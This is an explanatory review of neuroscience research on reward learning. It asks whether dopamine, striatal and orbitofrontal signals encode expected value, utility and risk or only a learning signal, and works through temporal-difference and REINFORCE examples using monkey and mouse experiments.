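# Does reward learning encode value, or only a learning signal? Neural evidence on expected value, risk and the guidance of choice

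## What separates a value from a learning signal?

Reward learning is a change in behaviour caused by good or bad outcomes. A dog that has heard a bell before many meals starts to salivate at the bell, and a cat that once found food after pressing a lever presses it again. Over several decades, neuroscientists have recorded neurons in the midbrain, striatum and prefrontal cortex whose activity changes with the size and probability of a coming reward and with the animal's preferences among rewards. They interpret much of this activity with equations from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can.

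Researchers still disagree about what the activity is for. Suppose a neuron fires faster when a thirsty monkey expects a larger drink. The brain might compare that firing with the firing for another drink to choose between them. It might instead use the firing as a prediction, compare it with the drink that arrives, and adjust later behaviour based on the difference. Or the firing might track something that is only correlated with expected reward, such as how strongly the monkey is inclined to reach. All three possibilities would look much the same in a recording of a monkey waiting for juice.

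### Reward, value and risk

A reward is the outcome that drives learning at a given moment or, in a model, the number that represents it. Schultz (2015), in *Neuronal Reward and Decision Signals*, notes that the body has receptors for light and sound but none for reward, so only behaviour can show what an animal finds rewarding. In his account, rewards produce learning, lead animals to approach and choose them, and evoke pleasure and desire. He considers pleasure and desire very difficult to measure in animals, which is one reason research concentrates on learning and choice.

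A value is an estimate of how much reward will follow from a state (the situation an animal is in), an action, or a good such as a particular juice. The simplest kind is expected value, which is the sum of each possible reward size multiplied by its probability. Suppose a monkey sees a cue, such as a coloured shape on a screen, and then receives 4 drops of juice on half the trials and nothing on the other half. The cue's expected value is 0.5 × 4 + 0.5 × 0 = 2 drops. A different shape that is always followed by 2 drops has the same expected value.

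The two shapes differ in risk, the spread of possible rewards around the expected value. Researchers usually measure risk as variance, the average squared distance from the expected value. The variance is 0.5 × (4 − 2)² + 0.5 × (0 − 2)² = 4 for the gamble and 0 for the certain 2 drops.

Many choosers would not treat the shapes as equal, because the shapes differ in subjective value to them. Subjective value is what an option is worth to a particular chooser, and an observer infers it from choices. *Utility* is subjective value written as a function of amount. If a monkey's utility is the square root of the number of drops, the gamble is worth 0.5 × √4 = 1 and the certain juice √2, or about 1.41, so the monkey should take the certain juice. If its utility is the square of the number of drops, the gamble is worth 8 and the certain juice 4, so it should take the gamble. A preference for or against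 gambles can therefore come from the curvature of the utility function alone, without the brain separately estimating variance.

An option's worth may depend on delay and effort as well as size and probability, according to the glossary in *Representations of Value in the Brain*. A chooser could compare a quick sip of water with a slow trickle of juice by valuing both in a common currency, a single scale for unlike goods. *The Emerging Standard Neurobiological Model of Decision Making* (Wu and Glimcher, 2018) traces economists' justification for such a scale to Paul Samuelson, who showed in the 1930s that people whose choices are consistent behave *as if* they assigned each option a utility and took the highest. The theorem concerns only patterns of choice, so a chooser could produce the same pattern without assigning utilities.

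Utility and firing rates are also measured on different scales. Choices among apples and oranges show the order of a person's preferences but not their size. Even choices among gambles, under the stronger assumptions of John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, determine utility only up to an arbitrary zero point and unit. Firing rates are absolute quantities, between zero and about a thousand spikes a second. Wu and Glimcher describe how neuroscientists deal with this difference by looking for firing that rises in proportion to a utility calculated from choices. They then call the firing "subjective value" and say that it has a causal relation to action. That is a strong interpretation, because the firing can be proportional to utility whether or not it helps produce the choice.

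### The temporal-difference rule

Values have to come from somewhere, and for rewards that an animal meets repeatedly the usual model is temporal-difference learning, which the computer scientists Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto developed. At each step the learner computes a reward prediction error, the reward received plus the new expectation, minus the old expectation:

$$\delta = r + \gamma V(s') - V(s)$$

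Here $s$ is the state the learner has just left, $s'$ the state it has entered, $r$ the reward that came with the step, and $V$ the learner's current value for a state. The learner then moves the old value a little way in the direction of the error:

$$V(s) \leftarrow V(s) + \alpha\,\delta$$

The learning rate $\alpha$, between 0 and 1, sets the size of the move. The discount factor $\gamma$, also between 0 and 1, sets how much later rewards count. With $\gamma = 0$ only the immediate reward counts, and later rewards count more as $\gamma$ nears 1. Barto, in *Reinforcement Learning*, notes that one can set $\gamma$ to 1 when every trial ends after a finite number of steps, as a juice trial does.

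Suppose the monkey has seen the gamble cue many times and $V(\text{cue})$ is 2. The trial ends with the outcome, so the value of the next state is 0. If 4 drops arrive, the error is 4 + 0 − 2 = +2, and with a learning rate of 0.1 the value rises to 2.2. If nothing arrives, the error is 0 + 0 − 2 = −2, and the value falls to 1.8. Since the two outcomes are equally likely, the increases and decreases cancel on average and the value stays near 2. It keeps fluctuating because every outcome changes it, and in the long run its typical distance from 2 is about half a drop.

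A naive monkey learns the expected value gradually. Starting from $V = 0$, the value moves on average a tenth of the remaining distance on each trial, reaching an average of 1.3 after ten trials and 1.76 after twenty. The rule only corrects the running value after each trial, and the expected value is the point where positive and negative errors balance. The monkey can therefore learn it without knowing the probabilities or multiplying 4 by 0.5.

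Once the value has been learned, the error at delivery falls to zero for the certain juice but is still +2 or −2 on every trial for the gamble. The gamble's average squared error is 4, equal to its variance. A neuron whose activity follows the error therefore still responds strongly to risky outcomes after learning has finished, even though the two cues have the same value.

An error-coding neuron and a value-coding neuron would respond alike when the cue appears, so an experimenter who looked only at that moment could not tell them apart. Before the cue, the monkey cannot predict when it will come, and the value of waiting is close to 0. When the cue appears, no juice has arrived yet, so the error is 0 + 2 − 0 = +2, which is also the value of the cue.

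A value signal and a learning signal differ when the outcome arrives. If a third cue yields 4 drops nine times in ten, its value is 3.6, and the same 4 drops now produce an error of only +0.4 because the monkey expected more. A value signal is higher after this cue than after the even gamble, but an error signal at delivery is lower. An error signal must therefore rise with the outcome and fall with the expectation, and *Learning relative values in the striatum induces violations of normative decision making* used this criterion in people. When its statistical model of brain-imaging data from the striatum included both terms, the signal rose with the outcome and fell with the expectation. A correlation with the error as a single number would have been weaker evidence, because a signal that followed only the outcome would also correlate with the error.

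### One number, two uses

The equations above use $V$ only to compute an error, which then corrects $V$, but the same $V$ can also be used to choose between options. *Value representations in the rodent orbitofrontal cortex drive learning, not choice* (Miller, Botvinick and Brody, 2022) distinguishes these two roles. Choosing involves comparing the values of the available options and taking the best, while learning involves comparing a value with the reward that arrives and revising that value. The brain could use the same neurons for both roles or different ones.

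Many models let a single quantity do both jobs. In *A view-based decision mechanism for rewards in the primate amygdala*, the researchers fitted such a model to animals choosing between two objects whose rewards reversed from time to time. The chosen object's value moved by the learning rate times the difference between reward and value, and the other object's value moved the opposite way. The choice itself followed the softmax rule, which turns a difference between values into a probability:

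$$P(A) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\beta\,(V_A - V_B)}}$$

The parameter $\beta$ sets how strongly choice depends on the difference in value between the options. Let $A$ be the gamble and $B$ the certain 2 drops, and let $\beta$ be 5. The chance of choosing the gamble is 73% after a delivery has raised its value to 2.2, and 27% after an omission has lowered it to 1.8. The value used to compute the error on one trial therefore also affects the choice on the next.

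A learner can also choose without comparing values. A policy is the rule by which an agent turns its situation into an action, and it need not contain any values. Imagine an agent that stores one number $h$, its leaning towards the gamble, and takes the gamble with probability $p = 1/(1 + e^{-h})$. It also keeps a running estimate $b$ of the reward it usually gets in this situation. After choosing the gamble it changes $h$ by $\alpha(r - b)(1 - p)$, and after choosing the certain juice it changes $h$ by $-\alpha(r - b)p$. If the reward $r$ is higher than $b$, the agent leans further towards the option it just chose. Computer scientists call this family of algorithms REINFORCE and call $b$ a baseline. The baseline is a value in the full sense because it estimates expected reward, and the agent can learn it with the temporal-difference rule.

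Suppose this agent starts at $h = 0$, so that it takes each option half the time, with $b = 2$ and a learning rate of 0.1. If it takes the gamble and receives 4 drops, its leaning rises by 0.1 × 2 × 0.5 = 0.1, and the chance of gambling next time rises to 52.5%. If it had received nothing, the chance would have fallen to 47.5%. Judged by its choices alone, this agent looks rather like the one that compares values, but it adjusts more slowly.

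If we erase the values in both agents just before a choice, the agent that compares values sees a difference of zero, so softmax returns 50% whatever $\beta$ is. The agent with the baseline chooses as it would have done, because $h$ alone determines its action, but its learning changes. With the baseline stuck at 0, a delivery of 4 drops raises the leaning by 0.2 instead of 0.1, an omission leaves it unchanged, and a choice of the certain 2 drops, which used to leave it unchanged, lowers it by 0.1. The response to any single outcome is therefore wrong, but over many trials the changes still average out to the same direction, because a baseline affects how noisy the learning is and not its average direction.

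Some evidence suggests that real animals can resemble the second agent. *Mesolimbic dopamine adapts the rate of learning from action* found that a REINFORCE-type model fitted the early learning of nine mice better than a value-learning model with the same number of free parameters. The mice were learning to collect a reward that followed a cue, not to choose between goods, so the result does not carry over directly to choices among juices. Some researchers go further and argue that choice needs no values at all.

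### The brain areas and the methods

Midbrain dopamine neurons sit mostly in two clusters, the ventral tegmental area and the substantia nigra, and release dopamine far from their cell bodies. In the rat, a single neuron's branching fibre makes roughly half a million contacts with other neurons, which suits it to broadcasting one signal widely. Dopamine can change how readily the connections it reaches grow stronger or weaker. Schultz's group reported in 1997 that these neurons fire at an unexpected reward. After training, they fire at the cue that predicts the reward instead, and they drop below their resting rate when an expected reward doesn't arrive. Wu and Glimcher treat this pattern as a close match to the temporal-difference error.

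Much of the dopamine goes to the striatum, a large structure beneath the cortex that also receives cortical input and helps select actions. Researchers have studied its lower (ventral) part mostly for reward and its upper (dorsal) part mostly for action. One hypothesis is that the striatum works like a learner with a baseline, with the value estimate in the ventral part, the policy in the dorsal part, and dopamine training both.

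The orbitofrontal cortex is the part of the prefrontal cortex above the eyes, and the ventromedial prefrontal cortex lies near the midline, low in the frontal lobes. The two overlap, and authors draw the border differently. Damage to the ventromedial region in people has long been linked to indecision and poor judgement, according to *Economic and social values in the brain*. That review also distinguishes the value of a reward during consumption, the value anticipated while learning, and the value of an option during a decision, which can easily be conflated when a study reports "value activity".

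Wu and Glimcher group these areas in what they call the standard model. A valuation network, which includes all four, learns and stores the values of goods and actions. A choice network compares the values of the available options and selects the one with the strongest activity. They add that the two networks are heavily interconnected and that the division between them may become less clear as knowledge improves. *Orbitofrontal cortex control of striatum leads economic decision-making* complicates this model further by listing other areas with value signals, including the mediodorsal thalamus, a relay deep in the brain. A value signal in one area is therefore weak evidence that the choice is made there.

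Two of researchers' three main tools are single-neuron recording and functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI). A fine electrode beside a neuron records each impulse to the millisecond, so an experimenter can see what one cell does at the cue, the choice and the drink. But the sample is tiny. Schultz describes recording thousands of neurons over the years, one at a time, in monkey brains that hold more than two billion. fMRI covers the whole brain and works in healthy people, but it measures changes in blood oxygen that lag neural activity by seconds, and each measured point combines the activity of many neurons. If half of them fire more as value rises and half fire less, the point may show no change. *Distinct prediction errors in mesostriatal circuits of the human brain mediate learning* used fMRI and found signals for the value of a state in the ventromedial prefrontal cortex and prediction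 errors in the striatum, in the participants who learned the task well.

Optogenetics can show that neural activity affects behaviour, which recordings and brain scans alone cannot. Researchers give chosen neurons a light-sensitive protein, then switch them on or off with light through a thin fibre, for as little as a fraction of a second. However, the brain does not normally produce a pattern in which hundreds of neurons fire or fall silent together, and an effect may arise in another area that depends on them. Most such work uses rodents. *Medial orbitofrontal inactivation does not affect economic choice* called the causal evidence on orbitofrontal cortex and economic choice sparse, and attributed this to the difficulty of doing the experiments in humans and monkeys, the usual subjects of studies on such choices.

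### From correlation to use

The agent with the baseline shows why a correlation with value cannot distinguish a value from a learning signal. An electrode recording from the part of the agent that holds $b$ would track expected reward perfectly on every trial, and the agent would also choose sensibly. Yet the agent does not use $b$ to choose, which became clear only when $b$ was erased.

Value is also hard to isolate in real recordings because it correlates with other quantities. An animal is more attentive, quicker and more inclined to act when more reward is coming. *Robust and distributed neural representation of action values* examined one such confound, between an action's value and the policy. It used the difference between two actions' values as a proxy for policy and their sum as a proxy for the value of the whole situation. Most neurons that coded an action's value in the striatum,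 frontal cortex and hippocampus also coded the difference, the sum or both. A neuron that follows the difference between the gamble and certain juice could be comparing their values, or it could carry only a tendency to choose one of them, like $h$.

Researchers can separate the uses better by asking four things of a signal.

**Which variable does the neural activity follow?** Comparing options requires choice values, the expected rewards of all the options, including any the animal will turn down. Computing a prediction error requires an outcome value, the expected reward of the outcome about to be received. *Neural mechanisms of economic choices in mice* summarises recordings from monkeys choosing between juices. Some orbitofrontal neurons followed the value of one juice on offer, some followed which juice the monkey chose, and some followed the value of the chosen juice. Offer value would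 be an input to a comparison. Chosen value is harder to place, since a comparison would produce it but a prediction error would also require it as the expectation. In most tasks, the option chosen and the outcome received are so closely linked that choice value and outcome value are nearly equal. Miller and colleagues devised a task for rats that weakens this link.

One way to separate the two is by when the signal appears. A value that guides a choice must be present before the choice, while a value used to compute a prediction error must be present, or recoverable, when the outcome arrives. *Active maintenance of eligibility trace in rodent prefrontal cortex* reports that in earlier foraging tasks, chosen-value signals grew in many brain areas as the animals approached the place of reward, where the signals could be combined with information about the outcome. That timing is consistent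 with learning, but Miller and colleagues warn against relying on it, because choosing and learning happen inside the brain and may not coincide with the observable choice and outcome. An animal facing a choice may recall an earlier outcome and learn from it then, and an animal that has just been surprised may immediately decide what to do next time.

**What does interference change?** If the animal compares the values, silencing the neurons that carry them should make its present choice less sensitive to what is on offer. If the values only supply an expectation for learning, the present choice should be intact, but its outcome should have the wrong effect on the next choice, as it did when the baseline was missing. A lesion removes both uses at once, and silencing on every trial lets bad learning accumulate until the choices look disordered. Silencing only occasionally, at a chosen moment,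 and measuring both the present trial and the next avoids much of this. *Orbitofrontal cortex control of striatum leads economic decision-making* notes that lesions and inactivations of the orbitofrontal cortex have given conflicting results on choice, and these problems of design may be part of the reason.

**Does choice change when an outcome's worth changes, without new learning?** Suppose a monkey drinks juice until a drop is worth a quarter of what it was, then sees the gamble cue again in a test where all juice is withheld, so that it cannot learn anything new. An agent that calculates value from what each cue leads to and what that outcome is worth now gets 0.5 × 4 × 0.25 = 0.5 and switches at once to an alternative such as water. The literature calls such an agent model-based, and *Model-Free RL or Action Sequences?* describes it as one that learns where actions lead and what reward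 is available there. An agent that relies on a stored value of 2 chooses as before, because only new prediction errors could lower that value.

This manipulation, called devaluation, can show that a choice depends on the current worth of its outcome. If the choice does not change, the animal could be using either a stored value or a policy without values, and the test cannot tell which. Adjusting choices to changes in reward value seems to involve the striatum, and *A neuronal activation correlate in striatum and prefrontal cortex* cites work that links this ability to the rear of its dorsomedial part. Orbitofrontal neurons also follow such changes. *Theory Change in Cognitive Neurobiology* recounts that their response to the smell of a juice declines after the animal has drunk its fill of that juice. This makes them poor candidates for a fixed stored value, but it does not show that choices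 draw on them. Silencing the orbitofrontal cortex during the test can address that question, and Miller and colleagues cite several studies in which doing so impaired the animals' use of what they had learned. They caution that this kind of learning builds up over many sessions, whereas most recordings of value come from tasks in which animals learn and choose from one trial to the next, so the two may involve different mechanisms.

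## Do reward signals combine size and probability into expected value?

A cue can signal a larger drink or a more likely one. A neuron that tracked only size would respond more to a 50% chance of 4 drops than to a certain 2 drops, while a neuron that tracked only probability would respond more to the certain 2. Only a neuron that combined size and probability into expected value would respond equally to both, since each option yields 2 drops on average. Researchers have looked for such neurons mainly among midbrain dopamine neurons.

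### How the response moves from the juice to the cue

In *A Neural Substrate of Prediction and Reward*, Schultz, Dayan and Montague (1997) described monkeys that learned over several days to touch a lever for juice when a small light came on. As the monkeys learned, the dopamine burst moved from the juice to the light. When a trained monkey made a mistake and got no juice, dopamine firing dipped just when the juice was due, more than a second after the light. No outside event marked that moment, so the dip must depend on an internal estimate of when juice should arrive.

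The temporal-difference rule produces the same shift. Suppose the wait has two moments, A (the light comes on) and B (just before the juice), the juice is 2 drops, the learning rate is 0.1 and the discount factor is 1. On the first trial all values start at 0, so the only error is +2 at the juice, which raises B's value to 0.2. On the second trial, the error at the step from A to B is 0 + 0.2 − 0 = +0.2, which raises A's value to 0.02, and the error at the juice shrinks to 1.8. On the third trial the light itself produces an error of +0.02. After many trials A and B are both worth 2, and neither the step between them nor the juice produces an error.

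The error of +2 at the light never goes away, because nothing predicts the light. If an earlier cue reliably predicted it, the burst should move to that cue, and *Reward and value coding by dopamine neurons in non-human primates* (Alikaya, Rack-Wildner and Stauffer, 2017) shows recordings in which it did. The model needs a separate label for every moment after a cue to learn a separate value for each. Schultz and colleagues admitted that they had almost no idea how the brain would supply these labels.

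The response to a cue therefore reflects the difference between the cue's value and the value the animal expected just before it. An experimenter can infer the cue's value from the response only if that earlier expectation is the same on every trial, and even then only relative to that expectation. In Stauffer, Lak and Schultz's (2014) *Dopamine Reward Prediction Error Responses Reflect Marginal Utility*, each trial began with a spot on the screen that predicted an average of 0.65 ml of juice. The neurons fired less when a cue then predicted an average of 0.25 ml, even though that amount of juice has positive value.

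### Size and probability in one response

Schultz's laboratory first varied probability alone, using five cues followed by the same juice reward with probabilities from 0 to 100%. As the probability rose, dopamine neurons responded with a larger brief burst to the cue and a smaller one to the juice. Alikaya and colleagues cite four studies in which dopamine responses grew with probability in this way. The neurons can also show a slower, more sustained response before uncertain rewards, which seems to be a separate signal related to risk.

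In *Adaptive Coding of Reward Value by Dopamine Neurons*, Tobler, Fiorillo and Schultz (2005) then varied reward size as well as probability. Their monkeys received juice 2 seconds after a cue, without having to do anything for it. For one monkey, the five cues signaled no juice, a 50% chance of 0.05 ml, a 50% chance of 0.15 ml, a certain 0.15 ml, and a 50% chance of 0.5 ml. Their expected values were 0, 0.025, 0.075, 0.15 and 0.25 ml. The monkey licked longer in anticipation as expected value rose, so it had learned what the cues meant.

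The burst at the cue rose in the same order, although the neurons did not reliably separate the two lowest values. A straight line fitted to a typical neuron's responses rose from about 3 spikes a second for a cue that predicted nothing to about 6 for the best cue. The most informative cue predicted a certain 0.15 ml. It evoked more firing than an even chance of 0.15 ml but less than an even chance of 0.5 ml, so neither size nor probability alone can explain the responses.

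Tobler and colleagues measured each neuron's sensitivity to size and probability to check whether separate groups of neurons carried the two, with only the average combining them. Among 57 neurons, those more sensitive to size also tended to be more sensitive to probability, but one sensitivity accounted for only 23% of the variation in the other. This is evidence against two specialised groups, but many neurons could still weight size and probability unequally.

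The results also do not show that the neurons multiply size by probability. Adding the amount in millilitres to a fifth of the probability gives the five cues scores of 0, 0.15, 0.25, 0.35 and 0.6, which puts them in the same order as expected value does. The experiment varied probability only for the 0.15 ml drink. A stricter test would check whether the same rise in probability adds more firing when the drink is larger, as it must if the neurons multiply. Tobler and colleagues concluded only that the neurons encode a combination of size and probability, of which expected value is one example.

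Brain imaging in people gave more mixed results. In 2005 Brian Knutson and colleagues scanned people who were waiting to win or lose sums of money that differed in size and probability. Activity in the nucleus accumbens, a part of the ventral striatum that receives a lot of dopamine, followed the size of the possible gain. Activity in the medial prefrontal cortex also followed its probability. If dopamine neurons send the accumbens a signal that already combines size and probability, one might expect activity there to follow probability too. But an imaging signal pools many neurons and inputs besides dopamine, so the missing effect of probability is weak evidence against what recordings from single cells showed.

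### Millilitres or utility

Monkeys' choices do not quite follow expected value in millilitres. Stauffer and colleagues measured two monkeys' utility functions by offering them choices between gambles and certain amounts of juice. On one day, a monkey was indifferent between a certain 0.76 ml and a gamble with equal chances of 0.1 and 1.2 ml, so it valued the gamble above its average of 0.65 ml. The researchers set the utility of 0.1 ml at 0 and that of 1.2 ml at 1, which gave 0.76 ml a utility of 0.5. They then used 0.76 ml as an outcome in two new gambles and found the certain amounts the monkey valued equally to them, which had utilities of 0.25 and 0.75.

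The resulting curve grew steeper at small amounts, was straight in the middle and flattened at large amounts. Consistent with this shape, both monkeys sought risk when the stakes were small and avoided it when the stakes were large. The curve also predicted the certain amounts that the monkeys valued as much as 12 gambles the researchers had not used to build it.

They then recorded 83 dopamine neurons while the monkeys received gambles without choosing. The three gambles were 0.1 or 0.4 ml, 0.5 or 0.8 ml, and 0.9 or 1.2 ml, all at even chances. In each, the better outcome exceeded the average by exactly 0.15 ml, so neurons that coded errors in millilitres should have responded equally to all three. If the neurons coded utility, the error would be roughly

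$$\delta_U \approx U'(x) \times 0.15$$

where $U'(x)$ is the slope of the utility curve around that gamble. Economists call this slope marginal utility, and it was greatest for the middle gamble. The responses to the better outcomes had effect sizes of 0.7, 1.4 and 0.6, so the middle one was about twice as large as the others. The difference was significant in 27 of the 83 neurons taken singly.

For the worse outcomes, which each fell 0.15 ml short, the drop in firing across the population had no significant relation to the slope. The researchers suspect that dopamine neurons fire too slowly at rest for drops of different sizes to be distinguishable. The evidence that dopamine errors are in units of utility therefore comes mostly from better-than-expected outcomes. Alikaya and colleagues also show 17 neurons whose responses to unpredicted juice, in amounts between 0.1 and 1.2 ml, closely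 followed the shape of the utility curve.

A utility signal should also cover different kinds of reward, which Lak, Stauffer and Schultz tested in 2014. According to Alikaya and colleagues, monkeys showed preferences among rewards that were equal in amount, expected value and delay, and their dopamine responses followed the same ranking. Stauffer and colleagues describe these responses as putting risk and different types of reward on a common scale.

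*Dopamine neurons encode trial-by-trial subjective reward value in an auction-like task* measured value on each trial, rather than average preferences, by having monkeys bid for rewards. Some of the 268 presumed dopamine neurons responded to the cue in two stages, first to the mere appearance of a stimulus and then in line with the value that the monkey's bid revealed on that trial.

Some dopamine neurons do not fit this picture. *Reward Bases* reanalysed recordings from a monkey that received banana and juice. One neuron tracked subjective value whatever the reward, but another was tuned to juice. Both were recorded on the same day, so a change in the monkey's tastes between days cannot explain the difference. Some neurons also responded quite differently to the cues for the largest banana and juice rewards. If all the neurons signalled the same error, both cues should have raised firing,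 because the monkey preferred those rewards to the others. The population as a whole may encode value on a common scale even though not every neuron does.

Alikaya and colleagues conclude that dopamine neurons code the same variable that animals use to make decisions. The recordings support only the weaker claim that dopamine prediction errors come in units that match the animal's preferences. A learner needs a teaching signal in those units to acquire the preferences, even if it chooses by some other means. In the same review, Alikaya and colleagues add that when monkeys choose, dopamine responses reflect the value of the option already chosen, and that the neurons probably do not select options directly.

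### Is the signal an error in value?

In 2022 Huijeong Jeong, Vijay Namboodiri and colleagues proposed instead that dopamine marks an event as meaningful enough for the animal to look back for its cause. *Dopamine and the need for alternative theories*, an essay in The Transmitter by the head of the laboratory that proposed the theory, gives the example of someone who feels sick after eating at a new restaurant, thinks back, identifies the restaurant as the likely cause, and avoids it from then on.

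The probability that a cue came before a reward can differ greatly from the probability that a reward will follow the cue. Suppose a monkey hears 100 tones in an hour and gets juice just after 10 of them. A tone came before the juice 100% of the time, but juice followed only 10% of the tones. The animal can convert one probability into the other if it knows how often tones and juice occur, since 1 × 10/100 = 0.1. An animal that learns by looking back only has to do this calculation when something meaningful happens. Temporal-difference learning in its original form requires tracking the time since every cue that might matter, which Namboodiri considers impossible for a real animal.

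According to The Transmitter's *Reconstructing dopamine's link to reward*, the classic error model predicts that an animal's dopamine response will shrink as it keeps getting sugar at unexpected moments, while the causal theory predicts that the response will grow. Namboodiri's group found that it grew. The group reported that its theory predicted dopamine release better than the classic model in each of 11 experiments.

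Joe Paton, a neuroscientist at the Champalimaud Foundation in Lisbon, told The Transmitter that his group had run the same tests, in work not yet published, and could explain most of the data with prediction-error models. He thought Namboodiri's group may have refuted one version of the prediction-error model, but not the whole class. Namboodiri accepted the point but replied that no single version fits all the known results, so defenders of these models are in effect using different algorithms for different experiments.

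Dopamine "ramps" illustrate his point. In some tasks, dopamine rises steadily as an animal approaches a reward, even after long training. In the original model such a ramp should disappear, because a repeated error of +0.1 at the last step before the reward would raise the value of the preceding moment on every trial until the error was gone. Samuel Gershman of Harvard has shown that an adjusted error model can produce ramps. According to the essay, however, the adjustment leaves the animal with biased values that some other system then has to correct, and modellers can fit almost anything because they are free to decide what counts as a state.

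That freedom can also produce falsifiable predictions. Babayan, Uchida and Gershman (2018), in *Belief state representation in the dopamine system*, gave 11 mice a single odour followed by sugar water, with 1 microlitre per trial in some blocks of five trials and 10 in others. Occasionally they used a block with 2, 4, 6 or 8 microlitres instead. A model with one state for the odour predicts a response that rises steadily with the amount. In a model where the mouse guesses which kind of block it is in, one reward of 4 microlitres should leave it mostly believing it is in a 1-microlitre block, so the next 4 is better than expected. One reward of 8 should make it believe it is in a 10-microlitre block, so the next 8 is worse than expected.

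On the first trial of these blocks, the dopamine response rose steadily with the amount of reward. On the second trial it did not, and the model with guessed states fitted the response better. The mice's licking also changed as that model predicted, increasing after the smaller of the new rewards and decreasing after the larger. The same reward can therefore produce a different prediction error depending on which state the animal guesses it is in.

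Other findings challenge the classic model without supporting the causal theory. The dopamine burst at the reward does not always disappear completely once the reward is predicted. *Dopamine neurons learn relative chosen value from probabilistic rewards* mentions a monkey study in which 12% of neurons kept responding to fully predicted rewards, and suggests that the monkeys may have been less sure of what was coming because the task was harder. Luke Coddington of the Janelia Research Campus, who helped develop the rival account in which dopamine sets the rate of learning, considers such responses normal.

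In mice navigating a virtual maze, some dopamine neurons also responded to visual cues and others to movement. To explain this variety, Nathaniel Daw, Ilana Witten and colleagues proposed a model in 2024 in which each neuron computes an error from only part of the brain's information, while the population carries the full error. Joshua Dudman, who works with Coddington, objects that the model fits the data qualitatively but not quantitatively.

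The latest support for the error theory comes from work on how the brain does the subtraction, which earlier recordings left open. Mesa (2026), in *Reward-learning algorithm hardwired into dopamine circuit*, describes a preprint that Naoshige Uchida's laboratory at Harvard posted in October 2025. The researchers trained mice with an odour followed by artificial stimulation of dopamine fibres in the nucleus accumbens instead of water. D1 neurons there came to respond more to the odour, much as they do in mice trained with real rewards. When the researchers activated the D1 neurons with light, dopamine neurons fired a burst and then went quiet.

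Excitation followed by slightly delayed inhibition performs the subtraction in the temporal-difference rule. The excitation carries the new value, $\gamma V(s')$, and the inhibition subtracts the old one, $V(s)$. If D1 firing jumps at a cue and then stays level, the inhibition soon cancels the excitation, so the dopamine neurons fire only a brief burst. If D1 firing falls because an expected reward does not arrive, the delayed inhibition outweighs the excitation and dopamine firing dips. The relative strength of the two inputs would then act as the discount factor $\gamma$, which might help explain why some individuals are more impatient than others. Untrained mice showed similar responses, so the circuit seems to be in place before any learning.

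Namboodiri told Mesa that the preprint does not fully rule out his theory, because his theory also involves a difference between the values of the present and previous states. Kauê Costa, who was not part of the study, noted that other brain areas were still active in the awake mice. He also wanted to see whether stimulating the D1 neurons would change the animals' choices. The preprint makes the error theory more plausible by showing neural circuitry that could compute the error, but it doesn't explain why dopamine increased when Namboodiri's mice kept getting unexpected sugar.

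The dispute has limited bearing on expected value. Namboodiri's essay says that the signal in his theory resembles a prediction error in common tasks, and one of the most common tasks in the field is a trained monkey watching familiar cues for juice. Dopamine is also a signal for learning in both theories.

### What rescaling does to absolute worth

Tobler and colleagues first confirmed that the response to the juice itself depended on the prediction. One cue was followed by 0.05 or 0.15 ml and another by 0.15 or 0.5 ml, with the two amounts equally likely in each case. The same 0.15 ml raised firing after the first cue and lowered it after the second, as it should in any neuron that codes a prediction error.

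Three cues each signaled an even chance of receiving a set amount of juice (0.05, 0.15 or 0.5 ml) or nothing. When the juice came, it exceeded the average for its cue by 0.025, 0.075 or 0.25 ml. The neurons responded almost identically across this tenfold range, which the researchers had not expected. A limit on firing does not explain the result, because 43 of 55 neurons fired more for the largest amount than for the smallest when the juice arrived without a cue.

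The neurons seem to divide the error by the spread of rewards that the cue predicts. For an even gamble between nothing and $m$, the average is $m/2$ and the standard deviation (the square root of the variance) is also $m/2$. A delivery then gives

$$\frac{m - m/2}{m/2} = 1$$

whatever the size of $m$. Tobler and colleagues write at one point of dividing by the variance, but that would give scores of 40, about 13 and 4 for the three gambles, so the smallest drink would evoke by far the largest response. Only division by the standard deviation or the range produces equal ones. In these three gambles the average grows in step with the spread, so the neurons might have been adjusting to the average. A second monkey received gambles that partly separated the two, and the analysis gave what the researchers call limited evidence for spread.

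Stauffer and colleagues' gambles fit with this. The outcomes of each gamble were always 0.3 ml apart, so rescaling by the spread in millilitres would have left the differences in utility visible, while rescaling by the spread in utility would have erased them. The neurons therefore adjust either to physical amounts or only partly.

Rescaling lets a neuron with a narrow range of firing rates signal whether an outcome is good or bad at any stakes, but it makes learning from that signal harder. Suppose a synapse changes a stored value by 0.025 ml for each standard unit of dopamine response. For the 0.5 ml gamble, whose value is 0.25 ml, that is a change of a tenth. For the 0.05 ml gamble, whose value is 0.025 ml, one delivery doubles the value and one omission reduces it to zero. A step ten times smaller would suit the small gamble, but the large one would then take about ten times as many trials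 to learn. The only way to avoid this is to adjust the step to the stakes, which can't be determined from the rescaled response.

Some other signal must therefore keep track of absolute amounts. The dopamine response to the cue carries some of this information, since it still increased with the expected value of Tobler and colleagues' gambles. But it depends on what the animal expected a moment earlier, and can fall below the resting rate even when the cue predicts a rewarding drink. The monkeys' preferences were less affected by the range of amounts on offer. When Stauffer and colleagues measured utility again with amounts only up to 0.5 ml, the curve matched the first, steepening part of the original rather than the whole curve compressed into the smaller range. If the values behind those choices had rescaled as the dopamine responses to juice did, the curve should have changed shape.

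## Does the brain represent risk apart from expected value?

Dopamine neurons seem to scale their prediction errors to the spread of possible rewards, which requires an estimate of that spread. An animal could use the same estimate when deciding whether to gamble. But a curved utility function could produce the same choices without a separate estimate of risk, so researchers have looked for neural activity that varies with risk.

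They need cues for which risk and expected value don't rise together, and they can get them by varying the probability of a fixed reward. If a reward $m$ arrives with probability $p$ and nothing arrives otherwise, the expected value is $pm$ and the variance is

$$p(m-pm)^2 + (1-p)(0-pm)^2 = p(1-p)m^2$$

For a reward of 4 drops of juice this gives:

| Probability | Expected value | Variance |
|---|---|---|
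| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.25 | 1 | 3 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 4 |
| 0.75 | 3 | 3 |
| 1 | 4 | 0 |

Value rises throughout, while variance peaks at even odds. Across the five cues the two are uncorrelated.

### The slow rise before uncertain juice

Christopher Fiorillo, Philippe Tobler and Wolfram Schultz used this design in the five-cue experiment they published in 2003. *Explicit neural signals reflecting reward uncertainty* (Schultz, Preuschoff and colleagues, 2008) reviews the results. Besides the brief burst at the cue, at least a third of the dopamine neurons showed a slower rise in firing during the 2-second wait for juice. This rise was strongest when the chance of juice was even and weaker at higher and lower probabilities. The size of a neuron's slow rise was unrelated to the size of its burst.

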